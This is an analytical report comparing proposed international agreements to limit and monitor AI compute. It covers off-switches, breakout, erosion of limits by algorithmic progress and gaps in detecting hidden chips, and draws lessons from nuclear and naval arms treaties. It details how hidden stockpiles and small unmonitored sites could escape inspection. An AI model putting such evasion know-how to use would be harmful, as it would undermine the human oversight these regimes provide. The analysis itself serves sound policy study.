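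A state that left such an agreement would presumably keep the chips it had already received and lose access only to new ones. Belfield considers losing new chips a strong incentive to stay, because a stockpile soon goes out of date. The loss would be serious but gradual, leaving the state time to negotiate or look for other suppliers. It would not have that time if the chips could also be shut down from abroad.

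The protection would be very uneven, because an agreement among the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could determine every other state's supply. Critics could object, as they have to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the agreement would let some states have a powerful technology and deny it to others. Belfield expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

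China might not be a member, since Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included their main rival. Even so, the plan could improve China's position compared with the export controls of 2024, which denied it advanced chips and offered no conditions for regaining them. But China would then depend on its competitors to judge whether it had met the plan's conditions. It would have strong reason to keep building its own chip industry, and once that industry could meet its needs, the threat of a cut-off would have much less influence on it.

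### An international body with an off-switch

The most centralised design, from 2026, would place most of the computing power used for advanced AI under an international organisation, in a small number of monitored sites. The organisation would start with existing large training centres and might later merge them. It would develop the most advanced models itself, and states would use them for approved purposes. Quotas would give more weight to a country's population and needs than to its present share of chips. Members would share the technologies they developed with AI and would regain control of more computing power as trust grew.

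The organisation could punish violations by cutting off access to its models and, in the gravest cases, to compute in general. Members could also shut down chips remotely through a separate vote, with a suggested threshold of only about 30%. With ten equal votes, three states could stop the chips, and a state that wanted to keep its own running would need the support of seven others. The threshold is low so that a majority cannot shield a dangerous project. Remote shutdown would also work on chips that a state had kept after breaking the rules. The sites would be far from cities so that, in an extreme case, a member could bomb them without killing many people.

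A country that has hardly any chips today could gain far more from the quotas than it would risk. A leading state would give up most of its direct control, and a few hostile members could leave it with nothing. The promise to return some compute later would help it only if the organisation lasted that long. If the organisation broke up early, the countries hosting the sites would be best placed to seize them, so the choice of hosts could matter as much as the voting rules. The proposal is an outline rather than a draft treaty, and its 30% threshold is illustrative.

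### The proposals compared

The entries on collapse are inferences from how each arrangement would work.

| | MIRI agreement | MIRI-style treaty draft | Secure Chips Agreement | International compute body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stay | Monitored sites at home, with large data centres left in place | Monitored sites at home | Members' own data centres, listed in a registry | A few internationally supervised sites |
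| Who owns or controls them | Present owners | Present owners | Present owners | The organisation controls most of them |
| Who can switch them off | The technical body or the council, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The agency, overseen by a council majority | Nobody at first, though later hardware might allow it | The organisation, or about 30% of members |
| What remains allowed | Existing models, small training runs and approved medium-sized ones | Much the same | Advanced AI under national and international safeguards | Approved and monitored uses |
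| What a state gets for joining | Lawful access to chips, and assurance about its rivals | The same, with a vote for every member | The newest chips | A quota of compute, advanced models and shared technology |
| What is left after withdrawal | Only small groups of chips | Only small groups of chips | Existing chips but no new supply | Nothing that the off-switches can reach |
| What is left after a general collapse | Working chips at home, unless someone has disabled them | Working chips at home | Existing chips, which soon fall behind | Whatever is on the state's territory and still works |

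### Would the leading states sign?

The MIRI agreement depends on the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues concede that both would refuse it for now. In mid-2025 they judged that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into private data centres and stop using its lead. China would have to accept American inspectors too, and the ban on chip research would freeze its chip industry while it was still behind. China could buy manufacturing equipment from other members only with American consent. The agreement would also deliberately shut both countries out of the most advanced AI research, and Aarne and Petrie expected major states to reject being excluded in this way.

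Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. With Aarne and Petrie's values, a 10% risk is not enough to make the exit clause acceptable, but they score catastrophe as no worse than defeat. If a state that was sure to lose the race after a collapse scored extinction at −5 instead of 0, it should join if the chance of collapse was below 55%, up from about a third. This partly supports the reply, but a government could fully agree about the danger and still refuse to sign because it expected its rival to cheat.

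Scher and colleagues propose building trust gradually. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and an exchange of limited information, then open secure lines of communication and notify each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test methods of verification before the full agreement took effect. States would give up almost no compute in the early stages, and each government would see whether the other kept its word. The restrictions themselves would still take effect quickly, with inspectors monitoring the largest clusters from the first day and all clusters above 100 H100-equivalents by about the hundredth. A slower timetable would expose states to less risk at each step, but Scher and colleagues warn that it could give them more opportunities to hide chips.

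Scher and colleagues also conceded to political reality by letting states keep their chips. If members dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accepted a much shorter breakout time because existing AI services are valuable and because they thought strong inspection, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, would be enough. This arrangement would reassure a government while it remained a member, but much less so if it thought it might one day have to leave.

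Another answer to the objection is that refusing to cooperate is also dangerous, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack a leading state's data centres. On this view, countries such as France and Britain should form a coalition early and announce which developments they would treat as a threat, to give the leading states a reason to negotiate. These warnings might work, but they might also persuade a leading state to spread out and fortify its computing power, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

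Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement depends less on the United States or China changing its position. The United States and its allies already restrict chip exports, and could add a registry and audits even without a treaty. That makes it the easiest of these proposals to start. But it would also give countries outside that group the least say over their own chip supply, and those countries have the most reason to fear losing it.

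## How technical change wears down a compute limit

A compute limit can fail even if every member obeys it. Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit permits more capable models each year.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways technical change damages a regime. Developers might become able to train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without crossing the threshold, so the members would have to lower it. Or they might become able to train one on a group of chips small enough to go unmonitored, so inspectors would have to cover smaller groups. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks limits on compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

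A government that expects technical change to weaken a compute limit has a reason to keep compute in reserve even if it trusts its rivals to comply, because the rules could become useless within a few years. Barnett warns that states that see a ban coming may stockpile chips beforehand to keep some of them unmonitored. How much a government should worry depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

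### Estimates of the yearly fall

The most cited estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of adjustable parameters N and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model or its training data, and the other letters are constants. To measure progress, the paper replaces N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a later model counts as larger than its real size. The paper calculates the yearly saving from the growth rates that best fit the data. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

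Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a newsletter essay by one of the researchers behind that estimate, describes the estimate's weaknesses. The 95% confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The method also assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which is false. One critic argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

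Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They combined 38 tests of AI models into one capability scale and then used the equation

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the gain in capability from more compute and b the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe and differ in size, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k rests on only twelve models. One family by itself gives fourfold, another gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold.

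The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. For each of several scores on a capability index, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The lines for single scores range from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which a commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that the result depended on two models with unusually large training runs. Without those two, the weighted average drops to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

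These studies measure somewhat different things. MIRI measured *catch-up*, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with little compute. Catch-up can be fast because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), and MIRI's count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models. MIRI's data also come from 2023 to 2025, when developers began to build models that reason at length before answering. Such models score higher for the same training compute but need more compute each time somebody uses them. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests.

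Other recent summaries fall in between or lower. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of how quickly AI models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. The result is equivalent to a 2.5-fold fall in cost a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5.

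The right figure for an agreement depends on what its members want to prevent. If they want to stop a smaller power from obtaining what the leading laboratories already have, catch-up is the relevant measure and the high estimates deserve attention. If they want to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models, progress should be slower because there is no larger model to learn from. MIRI's proposed agreement aims mainly at the second goal, but it would leave existing models running, and people could learn from those unless the rules on research prevented it.

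A limit might itself slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. These were the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage in the paper's experiments was 6.3-fold for a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold for one of 3 × 10¹⁶.

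If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from bigger runs and relatively little from a stream of new ideas, so a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also stop much of this progress. This is the best reason to think a limit could last longer than the headline estimates imply. But the evidence is thin. The paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸, and none of the experiments tested improvements in data. The Epoch AI essay suggests that better data explains most of the gains, and notes that capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute.

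### Sixteen chips and two years

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week at half their top speed to reach the approval level of 10²² FLOP, and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. At the start of the agreement, an owner of unmonitored chips could therefore train small models, but training a forbidden one would be very slow.

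The table shows how long the same 16 chips would take to produce a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. It assumes that methods improve at a steady rate and that the chips do not change.

| Years since the agreement began | Needs fall threefold a year | Needs fall sixfold a year | Needs fall 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months | 6.5 weeks |
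| 2 | 81 days | 20 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3.4 days | 4 hours |
| 4 | 9 days | 14 hours | 16 minutes |

The last column extrapolates the catch-up estimate well beyond what its two years of data can support. But even the first column's rate would weaken the 16-chip rule. After four years, the model would need only 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, close to the amount its owner could use without approval. With a sixfold fall, the compute needed would drop below the approval level after about two years and seven months.

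To keep the training time at two years, the members would have to shrink the largest unmonitored group of chips. If this limit fell threefold a year, it would go from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. If it fell sixfold a year, that would take about a year and a half. Inspectors would then have to account for individual chips. Progress in distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate sites, would also push the members to lower the limit, because several small groups could then do the work of a large one.

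The agreement would not become useless when somebody trains a 10²⁴ FLOP model on 16 chips, since people could lawfully be running larger models already. Scher and colleagues proposed a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. As methods improve, the margin between the limit and the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks. If such a model would need 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, a developer could train it within the 10²⁴ limit after 4.2 years of threefold annual progress, or 2.6 years of sixfold annual progress.

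### Slowing the fall by restricting research

Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem. Their agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. This ban would cover much of the work on making training more efficient. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some restriction of this kind.

Even an imperfect ban would help. If it halved the pace of progress, four years would bring only as much as two do now. After four years, the 16 chips in the example would then need 81 days instead of 9 at the threefold rate, and 20 days instead of 14 hours at the sixfold rate. This would give the members two more years to agree on new limits or improve their inspections.

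Inspectors could check compliance with a ban by tracking known researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, and members could protect whistleblowers who report secret projects. Barnett points out that few people can currently advance the most capable AI, so a government that recruited many of them for a hidden programme would have trouble keeping it quiet. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its classified laboratories also cannot prove that it has no hidden programme.

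Drafters chose to limit chips because software and ideas are hard to control, yet the limit lasts only if governments also control ideas. Mistakes in controlling ideas would be hard to correct. A state can hand over a prohibited chip, but nobody can make researchers forget a better training method, and Barnett classes continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. Forethought favours a freeze on chips that would let AI improve through better software, which means accepting from the start that the limit will weaken.

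A ban on human research would also lose much of its force if AI systems could do the research themselves. Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. It could only if AI took over the remaining research tasks quickly enough and the compute needed to run it also fell quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew on the range of published estimates. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of such an acceleration, and attributes much of the uncertainty to poor measurement of how quickly AI becomes more efficient.

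The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new systems. A treaty would restrict training in particular, so progress under one might well be slower than in the model. Still, governments could not safely assume that freezing the number of chips would hold back the software that runs on them.

### Where enforcement breaks first

Koopmanschap and Barten study what happens to inspection as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They define the *enforcement breaking point* as the compute threshold at which a measure stops working, and apply it to three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips.

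Monitoring declared chips should still work fairly well as the threshold falls, because inspectors check each chip individually. Tracking new chips should too, because so few factories make them. Both become more expensive as more people gain the ability to break the rules. The search for undeclared chips fails first, because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

The limit of roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, for satellite detection comes from a test of software that detects data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s.

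Sales records and company documents cover more chips than satellites do, but they are better at showing who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI had traced more than three-quarters of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner but had located only 15%, about 3 million, in particular facilities. Governments could locate more, since Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites and had no power to demand answers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the remaining chips to owners, leaving around a million unaccounted for, but they could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also caution that the 10-megawatt limit depends on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

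Whether satellites are good enough depends on the treaty's threshold. On the assumptions used for the 16 chips, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, so the MIRI agreement would depend on registries, informants and inspectors from the start. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban only training above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site would need more than three years to reach. Satellites could do much to enforce that limit at first. But after two years of threefold annual progress, the site could train an equally capable model in about four months, and after two years of sixfold annual progress, in about one. A high limit is easier to enforce at first, but it allows more dangerous models and soon becomes hard to enforce.

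Better methods also make old hidden chips more useful. Suppose a state has an undeclared stock of chips that it cannot add to, and a tenth of them fail each year. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, what the stock can achieve still grows 2.7-fold a year. After four years, the surviving chips can do what 53 times the original stock could have done at the start. Inspectors who reasonably overlooked a small discrepancy when the agreement was signed might have to revisit it later.

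### Every tightening is a new negotiation

At the lowest of the three main estimates, the training limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep the same capability out of reach. Each cut would ban training runs that were legal the year before. Each reduction in the permitted size of unmonitored groups would bring in universities, small companies and countries that the original rules had hardly affected. Lowering the monitoring threshold for data centres from 10 megawatts to 0.1 megawatts would raise the number of monitored sites from at most about a thousand to at least ten thousand.

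The members would not all want the same revision. Better methods help states with many chips and states with few, but a state with few may value them more, because they let it reach capabilities that its hardware could not otherwise support. It could reasonably see each tightening of the limit as an attempt to take that gain away. If the members failed to agree, the outcome would depend on the deadlock rules. The old limit might stay in force and keep weakening, or members might lose permission to run their chips.

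Negotiators could try to avoid repeated bargaining with a schedule that lowered the limit automatically, but they would have to choose a rate. If they planned for the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year and it fell 16-fold, the limit would be 28 times too high after two years. If they made the opposite mistake, it would be 28 times too low, and members would have given up permitted training without any benefit. An annual review could correct the schedule, but with estimates this far apart, each government could find a credible study to support the figure it preferred.

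*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the amount of monitored compute must either expand over time or be large from the start. Starting large would mean fewer renegotiations, but states would have to accept the most intrusive version of the agreement when they had the least experience of one another's compliance.

Tightening the limit would hurt members most if somebody produced a dangerous model and they had to control everyday use as well as training. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and there is no known way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If inspectors could not check use reliably, hospitals and companies that had never trained a large model could lose computing power, even in a state that had complied fully with the agreement. A government deciding whether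 to join should therefore consider how much computing power it might lose under later versions of the rules, as well as under the first.

Reserves would come under the same pressure. Suppose the original agreement let each side keep a million H100-equivalents in storage, and technical progress tripled what each chip could do every year. After two years, those chips could do what nine million could have done at the start, even if neither side had added any. If the agreement then collapsed, the race would move faster than the one it had postponed, just as it would if chip stocks had grown. To keep the reserves no more dangerous than on the day they signed, members would have to shrink them by two-thirds a year, so each state would have to give up chips it had kept in case the agreement failed.

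## What past arms agreements show about keeping a fallback

A government that signed a limit on compute would have to plan for the day the limit ended. Governments have already faced that problem with bombs, uranium and battleships, and four cases are well documented: the Baruch Plan of 1946, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. A few chosen cases cannot prove a general rule, and famous ones probably include too many dramatic failures. But they provide evidence of what governments insisted on keeping and how quickly they recovered what they had given up, both of which are only assumptions in the models.

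### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

In early 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A board of consultants to its government, strongly influenced by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant that could easily produce material for bombs. The consultants thought inspectors would struggle to tell whether a country was using its own plant for peaceful purposes or to make weapons. If only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, any country that built or seized one would reveal its intentions.

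The consultants also planned for the agreement's possible failure. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others could seize those on theirs. During the transition, the United States would still have such plants on its own soil. The consultants wrote in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that if the plan broke down in those years, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

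The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but could do it in 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, or less if it had also prepared in secret. This was an early estimate of breakout time. Spreading the plants across countries would have given each host a fallback, but it would also have cut everyone else's warning from years to months.

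The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed most about who should make concessions first. Goldschmidt, a former adviser to the French delegation, recalled in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the United States would have handed over its know-how first, then its plants, then its bomb material, and finally its weapons laboratories and finished bombs. The Authority would have started with a survey of the world's uranium, which would have brought foreigners into the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up their bombs. The Soviet Union relied on keeping its military and industrial sites secret to protect them from atomic attack, and it would have lost that protection while the United States still had its bombs.

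Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of ratification, and only then consider how to check compliance, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. That order would have exposed the United States, which was shrinking its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army. Each government had proposed an order that would protect it if the other broke its word.

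Baruch also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishments for atomic violations. The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. In December 1946, the UN's atomic commission adopted the plan's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent.

*International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But voting for one commits a state to little. Britain supported a plan for international control of nuclear technology and decided within weeks to develop its own bomb in secret. An American law of July 1946 had ended Britain's wartime nuclear cooperation with the United States. Goldschmidt writes that the law encouraged other countries to start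 independent programmes too.

A fairer order of concessions might not have changed the Soviet answer. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet archives, says that Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The first Soviet reactor started six days before the vote, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949. The case is therefore weak evidence that the lack of a fallback caused the refusal, and better evidence that a state expecting to catch up soon will resist an agreement that stops it from trying.

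In June 1947, the Soviet Union proposed that countries keep their own nuclear plants and let international inspectors visit periodically. Western governments considered this too weak, though Goldschmidt thought it very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that followed 20 years later.

The American consultants' plan also had a technical weakness. It would have let countries run some reactors themselves on "denatured" fuel, which contained additives meant to make it unsuitable for bombs. Baruch already thought people were overestimating this safeguard, and 25 years later nobody had shown that it worked. An agreement that depended on it would soon have needed new rules.

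### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the right to civil technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let countries keep control of their nuclear plants. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

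The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban enrichment, the process that raises the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with less than 5% uranium-235 and bombs need about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. A member can therefore lawfully build much of what it would need for a bomb.

A member can also leave. Article X requires three months' notice and an explanation of the extraordinary events that have jeopardised the country's supreme interests, but it does not require the country to surrender its plants. The exit clause in MIRI's draft AI agreement uses similar language but would make a departing state give up its larger groups of chips.

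North Korea shows how a state can use its right to withdraw from a treaty. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants and stored about 8,000 used fuel rods under inspection. It did not have to finish dismantling the plants until an American-led group had completed two replacement reactors, so it kept the plants as a fallback in case the reactors were never finished.

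The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, effective the next day. By October it claimed to have extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb.

North Korea was able to restart its nuclear plants quickly because it had frozen them instead of destroying them. But it is the only one of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's about 190 members ever to announce its withdrawal. Japan has been a member since 1976, even though it has enrichment and reprocessing technology and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. A fallback made North Korea's exit possible, but its hostile relations with the United States were probably a bigger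 reason it left.

Governments have tried to make national enrichment unnecessary by guaranteeing a fuel supply. The IAEA owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it describes as a last resort for countries that lose their supply in exceptional circumstances and cannot buy fuel elsewhere. According to an IAEA factsheet (2017), this is enough for a typical reactor, which could power a large city for three years. The IAEA reports that donors contributed $150 million to cover at least 20 years of operation.

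No country had requested fuel from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank since it began operating in December 2019, according to the bank's host plant, cited in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This doesn't show that the bank has failed, because countries can value insurance they never use, and the commercial market has generally kept reactors supplied. But there is little sign that the bank has led countries with enrichment plants to close them, and its rules do not affect their right to build more.

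The conditions for using the IAEA fuel bank weaken its guarantee of supply. World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* reports that a buyer must have a comprehensive inspection agreement and be in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that other governments accused of cheating could therefore lose access to the bank just when its suppliers were most likely to cut it off. Iran had another reason to distrust foreign supply, because it invested in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, in the 1970s but did not receive the enriched uranium it expected after its 1979 revolution.

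In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium, accepting that it would depend on other countries for reactor fuel. It now runs four reactors on imported fuel. It had no enrichment plants to lose and could buy fuel from several suppliers. It also secured the right to seek new terms if the United States later gave another country in the region a better deal.

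An international reserve of compute might similarly satisfy countries that have few chips. It would be less reassuring to a country that already had many, especially if the body running the reserve also judged compliance. The reserve would be easier to cut off than reactor fuel, because a reactor can run for a year or more on fuel already delivered, while a provider can end remote access to chips at once.

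### The Iran deal and the one-year margin

The 2015 deal between Iran and six other powers let Iran keep enriching uranium, within limits. Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take additional time. American negotiators wanted to extend the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and to keep it there for at least ten years. They hoped a year would be enough for inspectors to discover a violation and for governments to respond.

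Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in gas form. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia, removed the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium, and filled the core with concrete.

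Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of scrapping them, so it could reinstall them if the deal failed. The other governments' main concession, relief from sanctions, was also easy to reverse. A "snapback" procedure allowed a single government to bring back UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran complied for about another year, then began to exceed the limits step by step in July 2019. American officials estimated the breakout times below.

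| Date | Iran's nuclear programme | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the limits took effect | About 19,000 centrifuges installed | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016, with the limits in force | 5,060 centrifuges enriching, to at most 3.67% | About 12 months |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% resumed | 3 to 4 months |
| February 2023 | Enrichment to 60% under way since April 2021 | About 12 days |

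Iran used up most of the one-year margin within 18 months of first exceeding the limits. It had kept its engineers and spare machines, and the deal had allowed some research on better centrifuges. The newer models could do several times as much work as the old one. A fixed limit on the number of centrifuges would have weakened as centrifuges improved, just as a limit on the number of chips would weaken as chips improve.

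This capacity gave Iran something to bargain with, but it did not bring the United States back into the deal or protect Iran from attack. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*, European governments then used the snapback procedure because Iran had not fully resumed cooperation, explained what had happened to the stockpile or entered direct talks with the United States.

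In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). A new war began on 28 February. Heavy fighting wound down in April, but by November the two sides had no nuclear agreement.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the UN nuclear agency could not locate 440.9 kilograms of Iran's more highly enriched uranium, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. In September, the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

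Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) says that the 440.9-kilogram figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, and that failing to verify the stock does not prove Iran diverted it to weapons. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The attacks appear to have reduced what Iran can produce, but they also left other governments knowing less about what it already has.

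Iran's fallback was large enough to alarm its rivals but could not deter them. North Korea went on to build bombs, and no one has attacked its nuclear sites. Governments may conclude that a partial fallback is the most dangerous kind and hurry to complete theirs. Two cases cannot show this, though, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul long before the first nuclear test, which may also have deterred an attack. A reserve of compute could have the same fault as Iran's fallback if it brought a state close to a dangerous capability but took months to use, because rivals might attack during those months.

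The war also bears on Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection can make a state easier to attack. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and military action twice followed findings by the IAEA. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. According to Libnanews, the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. After the United States offered $20 million in November 2026 for information about Iran's nuclear work, Grossi wrote to assure Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. None of this proves that inspectors' findings helped anyone choose targets, but a state that believes they did will be less willing to show inspectors a reserve.

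### The naval treaties and the limits of a fixed ratio

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction. The five powers also agreed, with few exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years.

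Japan had wanted 70% of the American total but settled for 60%. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators and knew it would accept the lower figure. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in most of their western Pacific territory, which would make it harder for their fleets to fight near Japan. If the agreement collapsed, Japan's security would therefore depend on distance as well as on its share of ships.

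After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers soon competed in areas it left open. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so they built many cruisers close to the maximum of 10,000 tons. It also let them convert some unfinished warships into aircraft carriers, and two of the Japanese conversions took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The London treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but by then aircraft were starting to make battleships less important.

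Japan also prepared for the end of the treaties while it was still a party to them. It built the Mogami class of cruisers with six-inch guns, which put them in a less restricted category, but designed them so that shipyards could later fit eight-inch guns. It also designed several support ships for quick conversion into aircraft carriers. Much of this was legal, but it shortened Japan's breakout time without changing the totals that other governments counted.

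In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, whose limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan laid down the battleship Yamato, which displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty's maximum of 35,000. Its designers had started work in 1934, before Japan gave notice.

Japan had resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority, but the treaties had probably protected the country, because they held back the United States, which could build far more ships. Once the limits ended, American industrial capacity mattered more than the agreed ratio. In July 1940 alone, Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships. Japanese planners expected their fleet to be about 70% as large as the American one at the end of 1941, but only 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. This forecast was one reason some of them wanted to fight soon.

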